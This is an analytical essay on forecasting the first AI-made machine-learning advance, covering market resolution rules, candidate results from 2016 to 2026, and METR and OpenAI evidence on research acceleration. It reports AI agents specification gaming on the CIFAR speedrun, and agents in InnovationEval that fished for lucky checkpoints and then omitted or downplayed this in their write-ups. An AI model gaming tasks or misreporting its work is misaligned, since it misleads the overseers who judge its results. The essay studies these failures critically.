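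Some markets resolve on a company's public statement. Manifold's *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run* (2026) resolves "yes" only if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind officially confirms by the end of 2027 that an AI agent started and managed a large training run without step-by-step approval. Without such a statement it resolves "no", even if a company has had an AI do this privately. The title sets the threshold at $1 million, but the detailed criteria set it at $10 million. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* (2025) also counted the absence of a statement as "no", and resolved that way in August 2025.

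The probability in such a market is the chance of the event multiplied by the chance that the company confirms it in time. A forecaster who thinks an AI-run training run is 60% likely, and that a company would confirm one half the time, should answer 30%. The training-run market stood at 31%, which is compatible with believing that the event itself will probably happen. The market's description lists reasons a company might stay quiet, including fear of regulation and of looking reckless.

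### Arguments for and against counting unpublished work

The main argument for counting unpublished work is that people care about the advance itself rather than its announcement. If an AI system discovers a way to train models at half the cost, its owner can build better models that same month. The feedback loop that worries Chan and colleagues would strengthen even if nobody else knew of the discovery.

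Secrecy may also increase as the systems improve, as both the Manifold trader and Toner and colleagues suggested. A forecast limited to published work would then become less informative as the stakes rose, and a long period without a published advance could reflect a change in publishing policy. Outsiders already learn about new capabilities after some delay. Noam Brown of OpenAI remarked after the Olympiad that people at a leading laboratory "usually know where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else".

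However, outsiders cannot check unpublished models and results. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate, since a reputation for AI that does research attracts investors, staff and customers. Some commenters on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* distrusted the Olympiad result on these grounds, complaining that OpenAI had in effect awarded the medal to itself.

Mowshowitz quotes a more careful version of the complaint from the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao imagined a team of students whose leader gives them several days per problem, rewrites the questions, offers hints, submits only the best of six answers, or quietly withdraws the team if nobody succeeds. The students still write every solution, but their success rate could change enormously. Tao therefore declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance. Mowshowitz replied that such details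 matter mostly for comparing one model with another, because nearly all high-school students would score zero even with most of that help.

Mowshowitz's reply works for the Olympiad, where the main surprise was that a language model could do it at all. It is weaker for a first advance, because the leader's hints are exactly what a judge has to know about. The quiet withdrawals matter less, since a first advance needs only one success. To rule out luck, though, a judge would still want to know the number of attempts.

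Counting secret results would also mean that the question could only resolve "yes" or stay open, because no outsider can show that every company's private research lacks an advance.

The two sides are partly discussing different things, namely when a forecasting question should resolve and when the advance happened. Secrecy is a good reason for caution about resolving a question, but it doesn't change the date of the advance. Public results from an internal model should also count, because other laboratories can test them. A result that is never released is harder to handle. A forecaster can include it in a private estimate of what has probably happened, but should not expect a public question to resolve on it.

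### Model wordings

The wordings below assume that the question already defines a non-trivial advance. The narrowest leaves out internal models:

The advance counts only if people outside the developer's organization can use the AI system that made it and somebody has published the result. Its date is the first day both are true.

This one accepts internal models and uses the announcement date. It is close to Metaculus's rule, but a bare statement from the developer is not enough:

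> Any AI system may qualify, whether or not it has been released. The date of the advance is the first day on which a public report describes it in enough detail for outside experts to test it. A statement that an advance exists does not count if it omits the method.

A third wording backdates an event that a company reveals later:

> Any AI system may qualify, even if its developer at first kept the advance secret. The date of the advance is the day the system obtained the result, according to dated records that an independent reviewer has examined. If the records show only a period, the date is the last day of that period. Evidence may appear up to three years after the deadline.

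Requiring dated records guards against false claims of priority. Once a training method is widely known, a company could assert that its own model had found it a year before, and outsiders could not tell whether the model had instead learned it from written accounts. The Olympiad traders worried about this kind of contamination. Christiano's approach of asking for better evidence after a longer delay is sensible here too.

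To count results that stay secret, a question needs people with access:

> Any AI system and any result may qualify, including a result that remains secret. Three experts with no financial ties to AI companies examine the developers' records in confidence and publish only their verdict and the date. If the leading developers refuse access, the question is void.

Suppose an internal model finds a much better optimizer on March 10, 2027. Its developer publishes the method on November 5 and releases the model on February 20, 2028.

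| Wording | Date if the company publishes | If the company never publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Released models only | February 20, 2028 | No |
| Public announcement | November 5, 2027 | No |
| Backdated | March 10, 2027 | No, unless the method and records come out another way |
| Experts with confidential access | March 10, 2027 | March 10, 2027, if the experts gain access |

Given the same facts, a forecaster who had named 2027 would be right under three of the wordings and wrong under the first. The confidential panel comes closest to what most people want to know, but it depends on companies that have little reason to cooperate. The backdated wording is the best choice for most public questions because it keeps the date of the event and still gives outsiders something to check. However, a "no" stays provisional for three years, so anybody who uses this wording should also give a date for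 the announcement, which people can score sooner.

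## Checking whether it has already happened in public

Computers designed parts of machine-learning systems years before chatbots became common. Anyone forecasting the first advance must therefore explain why those early results do not count, or accept a date in the past. The public candidates range from a 2016 search for better image classifiers to experiments by coding agents in the second half of 2026.

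### Search programs, 2016 to 2023

Neural architecture search uses a program to design neural networks. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google described an influential version in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A small network called the controller generated descriptions of other networks, specifying details such as the size of each layer's filters and which layers to connect. Software then built each network, trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny labeled images, and measured its accuracy. After a good result, the software adjusted the controller to make similar designs more likely. The search tried 12,800 designs. The best one misclassified 3.65% of the test images, 0.09 percentage points less than the best comparable human design.

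Later searches achieved much more. EfficientNet, a family of image models that Google published in 2019, began as a small network that a search had designed. Two researchers then enlarged it using a rule they had devised. The largest version matched the accuracy of the best earlier model with about an eighth of the parameters, and many engineers adopted the family.

These gains were real, but the case for crediting the program is weak, because people had specified the parts it could choose from. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random choices from the same sets of parts did about as well as several leading search methods. This suggests that most of the credit belongs to the people who specified the parts.

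In 2017, Google ran another automated search, this time for a better activation function, the simple formula that each unit of a network applies to its input. The winning formula, named Swish, multiplies the input by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the input. A layer design based on Swish is now part of Meta's Llama and many other large language models, so the formula easily passes the tests of scale and adoption. It fails the test of novelty because human researchers had proposed essentially the same formula in 2016.

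The Lion optimizer is harder to dismiss. Chen, Liang and colleagues at Google and UCLA presented it in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). Their search treated an optimizer as a short computer program. It started from AdamW and made copies with random edits, inserting, deleting or altering one statement at a time. Each edited program trained a small model, and the programs that did best became the parents of the next round. Many of them worked only on small models, so the researchers tried the winners on progressively larger tasks. They then removed statements that had little effect, until the program came down to three lines:

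- c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- θ ← θ − η(sign(c) + λθ)
- m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

θ is one of the model's parameters, g is its gradient (how strongly and in which direction changing θ would change the loss), and m is a running average of past gradients. The learning rate η sets the size of each step, λ pulls the parameter gently toward zero, and β₁ and β₂ control how quickly old gradients fade. Unusually, the second line keeps only the sign of c, so apart from the pull toward zero, every parameter moves the same distance however strong its gradient is. Lion also uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per parameter instead of two.

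Chen and colleagues reported that Lion raised accuracy on a standard image test by up to 2% and trained image generators with up to 2.3 times less computing, with smaller benefits for language models. Google used Lion in its search-advertising system, and the startup MosaicML used it to train MPT-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. But *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* found that Lion trained language models only about as well as AdamW.

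Who deserves the credit for Lion is debatable. The edits were random, which gave no basis for predicting that signs would work, and people chose the starting point, the sequence of tests and the final simplification. But no person had the idea either. A forecasting question has to specify whether a search program of this kind counts as an AI system. If it does, and if saving memory is enough of a gain, the first advance had happened by February 2023.

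### Three results from 2025

The AI Scientist, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), is a system that uses existing language models to produce whole research papers. It collects ideas in a field the user names and drops any that closely resemble papers in an academic search engine. It then writes code and runs experiments, branching into several versions and continuing from the best. It writes up the results in a blank conference template, and an automated reviewer grades the paper.

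In 2025 the researchers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organizers' consent. The reviewers knew that AI had written some of the 43 submissions but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it as they had planned. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

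Nobody edited the papers, but people picked the most promising outputs at each stage. They made the final choice on modest criteria, checking that the idea fit the workshop's topic, that the code ran and implemented the idea correctly, and that the formatting was right. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers among many others, at greater total cost. That is fair, but telling good work from bad is a large part of research, and people did some of it here.

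A bigger problem is that the paper may not be important enough to count. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team reviewed its three papers and concluded that none was good enough for the main conference. The accepted paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about disappointments in deep learning but gave other researchers no method to adopt.

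AlphaEvolve produced something useful, but people did more to set it up. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a process in which an engineer supplies a working program and writes an evaluator that can score any new version automatically. Gemini models propose edits, and the versions that score best go into the prompts for the next round. The method resembles the search that found Lion, except that the edits come from language models trained on a great deal of code.

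Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the software that trains Gemini. Multiplying large matrices takes up much of the training, and the software has to cut each matrix into tiles that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve found a better way to choose the tiles. Google DeepMind reported that this made one important piece of code 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

Google obtained this gain on a large model, so it clearly holds in one, but the only evidence for the figure is Google's own report. Choosing tile sizes is also systems engineering, which would probably rate as moderate at best on METR's scale, and Google's engineers had already identified the code to improve.

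Another DeepMind team produced the most original result of the year. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and an update rule determines how it changes after each success or failure. Researchers had nearly always written these rules by hand. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that is a neural network. Many game-playing agents learned using the rule, while an outer process repeatedly adjusted it to make their scores rise faster. After training on 57 Atari games, the rule beat every existing one on that benchmark. It also outperformed several leading human-designed methods on games that were not used to discover it.

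That is a large gain, and the rule contained something new. The agents learned to make predictions whose meaning nobody had specified, and some of these anticipated important events such as upcoming rewards. The objection is again about credit, because people designed the rule's inputs and outputs and the outer process, and ordinary training filled in the numbers. Anyone who credits the AI system has to explain why every trained network shouldn't also be credited with inventing whatever it learned. One possible answer is that this network learned a general method for training other networks, which is what machine-learning researchers try to invent. But the published tests were games, so they provide little evidence about whether the rule would help train a language model.

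### Candidates from 2026

Most of the 2026 candidates come from coding agents, which need much less human preparation than AlphaEvolve. Prime Intellect gave its agents a rulebook and a one-paragraph instruction. With so little human help, credit is easier to assign, and the main doubt is whether the work is original.

METR (2026) found NanoGPT speedrun records credited to agents, and those records relied on known methods. The records that Prime Intellect's agents set in May, after about 14,000 hours of chip time, also relied on known methods.

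A July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, reports a more interesting case. The CIFAR speedrun is a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible. Anthropic's Fable model set a new best time by starting with shrunken images and enlarging them as training went on. Small images carry less information, so training needs slightly more steps, but the early steps are so much faster that the total time falls. Four of Fable's five runs found some form of the idea, and each solution was timed 200 times to rule out luck.

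This technique, called progressive resizing, was already standard in speedruns on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR contest. Transferring a technique between two similar image contests is fairly obvious, so "moderate" on METR's scale seems a better grade than "deep". As the title indicates, Fable was also very good at specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose, so anyone judging its results has to check them closely.

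This shortage of original ideas does not extend to mathematics, where papers OpenAI published in October 2026 contained original work by an AI model. One likely reason is that a computer can check a formal proof with certainty and little computation, while testing a new training method takes many noisy runs, and the method may still fail in a larger model. Another is that the mathematics came from an internal model, whereas the speedrun agents used models that anyone could buy or download.

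### InnovationEval: matching a technique the agent has never seen

Announced successes give a distorted picture of what AI systems can do, because failed attempts usually go unreported. A controlled test sets the task in advance and reports every outcome. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. It measures whether an agent can invent a technique as good as one in a recent paper that was not in its training data.

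The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Roughly, the model makes predictions when given a failed attempt and feedback on it, and training then pushes it to make the same better-informed predictions without the feedback.

Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 a strong existing method as a baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours each, or about four months on one chip. Neither agent had internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyze the results and decide when to stop. Epoch then measured how much each agent's method improved on the baseline, as a share of SDPO's improvement.

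On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35%. But it made training much slower, so Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time. It also excluded the part of the gain that came from rerunning nearly identical experiments until one looked good by chance. These adjustments reduced the figure to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to.

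Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Fable described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. Both agents also wrote at length about mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A judge therefore has to examine or repeat the experiments rather than rely on an agent's own account of an advance.

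The result is good evidence that these models could not reliably do original post-training research in mid-2026. It is weaker evidence against a first advance, which needs only one success. If each model had a one-in-twenty chance of matching SDPO, both would still fail about 90% of the time. Epoch also set a demanding target by comparing the agents with a single technique already known to work. Many human projects would fail the same test, and a smaller improvement could still count as non-trivial if the idea were new.

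### METR's expenditure horizon

InnovationEval required a large gain from a new idea. In July 2026 METR instead looked for small gains on a problem people had already worked on intensively, and compared their cost with that of human labor. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget.

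METR first estimated the cost of human progress on the NanoGPT speedrun. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records took about 140 hours in total and produced a combined improvement of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, then scaled these estimates up because they were lower than the contributors' own. It settled on about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

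Six models then worked on the contest's 78th record, a script that took about 86 seconds to run. Each had up to $10,000 over five days to cover its own running costs and the use of 32 H100 chips. Because training times vary by chance, METR reran every solution reported as an improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared in these reruns. Opus 4.8 had a real gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 one of about 1%, comparable to one or two human records.

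At METR's estimated price, a person would have achieved 1.5% for about $3,750. The expenditure horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

Some of the changes were good engineering. GPT-5.5 timed the steps in its training logs and then rewrote the code that loads the text, for a gain of about 0.4%. The contest's maintainer called this change the "coolest one". Opus 4.8 got most of its gain by spending a larger share of the steps on the final stage of training, which uses longer passages of text. Other changes, such as freezing part of the network when the loss had almost reached the target, were too closely fitted to the contest's exact target loss, and the maintainer would have rejected them. METR estimated that the acceptable changes gave Opus 4.8 a speed-up of roughly 0.9% and GPT-5.5 one of roughly 0.5%, which were about 60% and 50% of their total speed-ups.

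An agent that can make a 1% improvement for a few thousand dollars may not find another 1% if it is run again. METR thinks agents are limited in the kinds of improvement they can find, so they find the easy ones quickly and then stall. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the script, most of them different combinations of the same few settings. METR also estimated that an original change to the speedrun takes people about eight times as much effort for each 1% as one copied from existing work. An agent told only to reduce the time would therefore do better to copy existing work until there is nothing left to copy.

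The expenditure horizons are rough because they depend heavily on the assumed price of human work. At $1,000 for each 1%, both fall below $200, and at $10,000 they rise to $14,400 for Opus 4.8 and $9,400 for GPT-5.5. The measured gains do not depend on that price, but they come from one very small language model and a script that already included some improvements by agents. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on the speedrun. Such training would inflate the results. METR's setup was also wasteful, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, although METR doubts that a more efficient setup would have raised the final gains much. The agents also worked without people, and a person working with an agent might do better than either alone.

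### Results for newer models

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* noted that the newest generation of models could produce different results. The closest thing to a retest is Prime Intellect's August 2026 experiment on the speedrun's optimizer track, which included the two best models from METR's test as well as newer ones. The table gives each model's best result; fewer steps are better.

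| Model | Training steps needed | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Human record | 2,600 | 100% |

Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day, so the order of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 is weak evidence of which is better. Fable 5's lead is far too large to be noise. METR's figures therefore probably understate what agents could do only a month later.

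The two experiments measured different things, however. METR's agents started from a recent record, so any real gain was new to the contest. Prime Intellect's agents started from an ordinary baseline and knew that a better method existed, so most of their progress was rediscovering known improvements.

Nearly all the models came up with the same ideas. The better models experimented more carefully. They repeated borderline tests, removed ingredients that had stopped helping, and returned to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. These are real research skills, and a system with them is more likely to recognize a good new idea if it ever produces one.

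Epoch tried newer models on InnovationEval, but GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so their runs cannot show whether they are more inventive. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. Epoch plans to expand and repeat the test.

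Two results from November 2026 concern tasks without a ready-made score. FrontierML, a benchmark from Synthetic Sciences, tested five models on 25 machine-learning research challenges, with 12 hours and access to H100 chips. The models had to devise their own experiments and measures of success, and all five fell short of the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests of public models. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A useful new evaluation would have been a modest contribution to the field.

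### The candidates compared

The table below applies the tests for a non-trivial advance to each candidate. Several of the entries are judgments that another grader might change.

| Candidate | Gain | Novelty | Larger models | Adoption | AI system's share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search, 2016–2019 | Tiny at first, large by 2019 | New combinations of known parts | Yes, for images | Wide | Low |
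| Lion, 2023 | Saves memory; little or no gain in speed for language models | Fairly high | Works at 7 billion parameters | Some, including outside Google | Disputed |
| AI Scientist's workshop paper, 2025 | None, a negative result | Low | Not applicable | None | High, though people filtered the outputs |
| AlphaEvolve's tiling method, 2025 | 1% of Gemini's training time | Moderate | Yes | Google | Shared, since people chose a narrow target |
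| Discovered reinforcement-learning rule, 2025 | Large, on games | High | Unknown for language models | Unclear | Disputed |
| Fable on the CIFAR speedrun, 2026 | A new best time | Moderate | Technique already common on larger image sets | Unclear | High |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in METR's study, 2026 | 1.5% and 1% | Low | Unknown | Maintainer would accept about 70% of the ideas | High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in InnovationEval, 2026 | 15% of SDPO's | Very low | Unknown | None | High |

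The older systems score better on importance, while the newer ones score better on how much credit the AI deserves. No candidate clearly does well on both, so the date of the first advance depends on which criterion is given more weight.

| What the definition requires | First public candidate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Any automatic search finds a better design | Zoph and Le's architecture search | 2016 |
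| Also, another company uses the new method in a language model with over a billion parameters | Lion | 2023 |
| A language model proposes an improvement that speeds up the training of a leading AI model | AlphaEvolve | 2025 |
| An AI system carries a project from idea to finished paper and passes some form of peer review | The AI Scientist | 2025 |
| From no more than a broad goal, an AI system finds a "deep" idea or an exceptionally large gain, and an independent group reproduces it | None by early December 2026 | Open |

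The discovered reinforcement-learning rule comes closest to the last definition. It fails because people supplied much more than a broad goal.

The first advance could already have happened, because the last definition dates an advance from the day a system obtained its result. If another laboratory found that one of Fable 5's optimizer recipes saved a fifth of the cost of training a much larger model, the first advance would date from the summer of 2026. Earlier results may exist inside companies. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

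## Finding out what internal models have done

Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence to judge whether an internal model has already made a machine-learning advance. Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and nearly all of it concerns how fast research is moving or how much of the work AI systems do, rather than individual results.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its assessment on November 5, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes it. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used to train models, headcount and AI use. METR took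 no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented". (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's internal systems.

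METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

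When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case their scores understate what they can do.

Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The internal models' scores make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz writes that somebody could argue this from the public models alone, so an outsider who tracked only released models could reasonably have missed the acceleration.

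METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The 80% figure is a judgment by people who had seen the evidence, and METR called it substantially uncertain.

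### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and it redacted most of METR's best evidence. According to METR, the company explained that the confidential details could help competitors make faster progress. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

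According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress are probably the greatest loss for someone forecasting the first advance, because an important new training method would show up in them first.

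The redacted evidence may not settle the matter. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. But METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

METR disclosed pressures on its own work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access in the future if it criticized a company's redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

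METR's conclusion deserves more weight than a company's own account because the evaluators could check what employees told them against internal data. According to Mowshowitz, they also had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were not just confirming what they already believed. But readers cannot repeat the analysis, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

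### Faster progress without an AI discovery

A company can double its pace of research without any AI system originating an idea. Suppose its researchers have a hundred ideas worth testing, and each takes four days to test, mostly spent writing and debugging code. If agents cut that to two days, the company finds the good ideas twice as fast. Its models improve sooner, and its benchmark scores rise faster.

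An AI system could also make an advance that did not show up in the scores. Suppose an internal model invented a training method in September 2026 that saved 2% of the computing power. Most forecasters would count it if the idea was new and worked in large models, but nobody could detect it in an index whose growth METR could estimate only to within a factor of nearly two.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR reported that AI could not yet make contributions to the most important parts of model training that were both highly significant and fully autonomous. But researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon.

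This is fairly good evidence that no spectacular first advance had happened at Anthropic by late October 2026, but much weaker evidence against a modest one. A contribution can be non-trivial without being highly significant, and an AI system can deserve credit for an idea even if a person set the broad goal and restarted the program after a crash. A new method for supervising or compressing models might fall outside the "most important parts" of training. The finding also concerns only one company.

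"Signs of life" is hard to interpret without the redacted details. It could mean that a model had proposed a good idea which people then developed, or only that its failed attempts had become more intelligent. A forecaster can reasonably raise the probability for the next year or two because of the phrase, but it does not establish that the advance has already happened.

### The early-warning threshold

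Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to its models' abilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in the July 2026 version. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

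In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

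In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR had also read a private version. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

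In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Shortly before METR published, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the filing American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

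The dispute is over a difference of a few hundredths, far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Anthropic's public statement accurately described its central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the company was well short of doubling. When a company says only that its models are below a threshold, they could be almost any distance below it, so forecasters should look for how far below they are.

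Crossing this threshold would still not count as a first advance, because both conditions concern the pace of progress and its cause. Agents that only write code and run experiments could meet them.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has published more figures about its internal use of AI than most outsiders would have expected. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that people can direct to do well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

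The definition describes a capable assistant. An intern given a well-defined task has not chosen the problem and usually has little freedom over the method. Similarly, OpenAI says that in its own work people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to make a system larger. Such a system could make a first advance if somebody gave it a broad enough task, but reaching the goal does not imply that it has made one.

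By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of computing for every workday of human labor in the research organization. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. These figures measure effort, so a day an agent spends on a bad idea counts as much as a day spent on a good one.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and plans, building, running, analyzing and communicating. All kinds of work grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of what the agents wrote. This suggests that researchers were mostly asking them for other things, though the agents could still have had original ideas, since an idea takes few words.

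More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome. The outcome of a routine task is usually clear by the end of the day, but it may take months to learn whether a new research idea was any good, so the figures could be missing the tasks most likely to contain an advance.

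OpenAI published newer figures on November 18 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

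A success rate of this kind depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. The rate understates improvement if researchers assign harder work as the agents improve, and overstates it if they learn which tasks agents usually fail and stop assigning them. Even a rate of 100% would not settle whether an AI system had itself made a non-trivial advance, because people set the tasks.

OpenAI has the usual commercial reason to exaggerate, but its statements are not pure advertising. It warned that overall progress probably would not keep pace with its figures, and that a rise in experiments per researcher coincided with a large increase in available computing power. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the same weekend its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The usage figures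 are probably reliable for what they measure. The announcement that the intern goal had been met deserves less confidence, because it rests on OpenAI's own measurements and definition.

### Code counts and staff surveys

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic cautioned that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

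In July METR (2026) published a note that tried to convert the figure into a gain in research. Its author, Thomas Kwa, assumed that a new line of code was worth as much as an old one and applied several standard formulas from economics. The simplest, called Cobb–Douglas, treats a researcher's output as coding multiplied by everything else, with each raised to a power equal to its original share of working time. If coding took half of the time and code output rises by a factor of 8, total output rises by

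8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

Every formula in Kwa's note gave a gain above 2, but this result depends on the extra code being useful. One reader objected that teams may test more product ideas while finding good ones about as often as before. Another considered the case in which coding and other work are needed in fixed proportions. In that case, if coding took half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could at most double their output, and nobody would have a use for eight times as much code. Kwa acknowledged that others at METR disagreed with the conclusion.

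Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how employees used the company's models. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, and the questions were poorly framed and not detailed enough. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

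Readers could not check the rest of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

The AI safety organization Redwood Research had similar complaints about a survey in which Anthropic's staff appeared to be four times as productive with Mythos. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood wanted to know what question the staff had been asked and how long they had spent answering it, and suggested that Anthropic omit such surveys if it did not think they meant much. In any case, an employee's impression of being faster is poor evidence about who had an idea, since people who work with an agent all day may not remember whether they or the agent suggested it.

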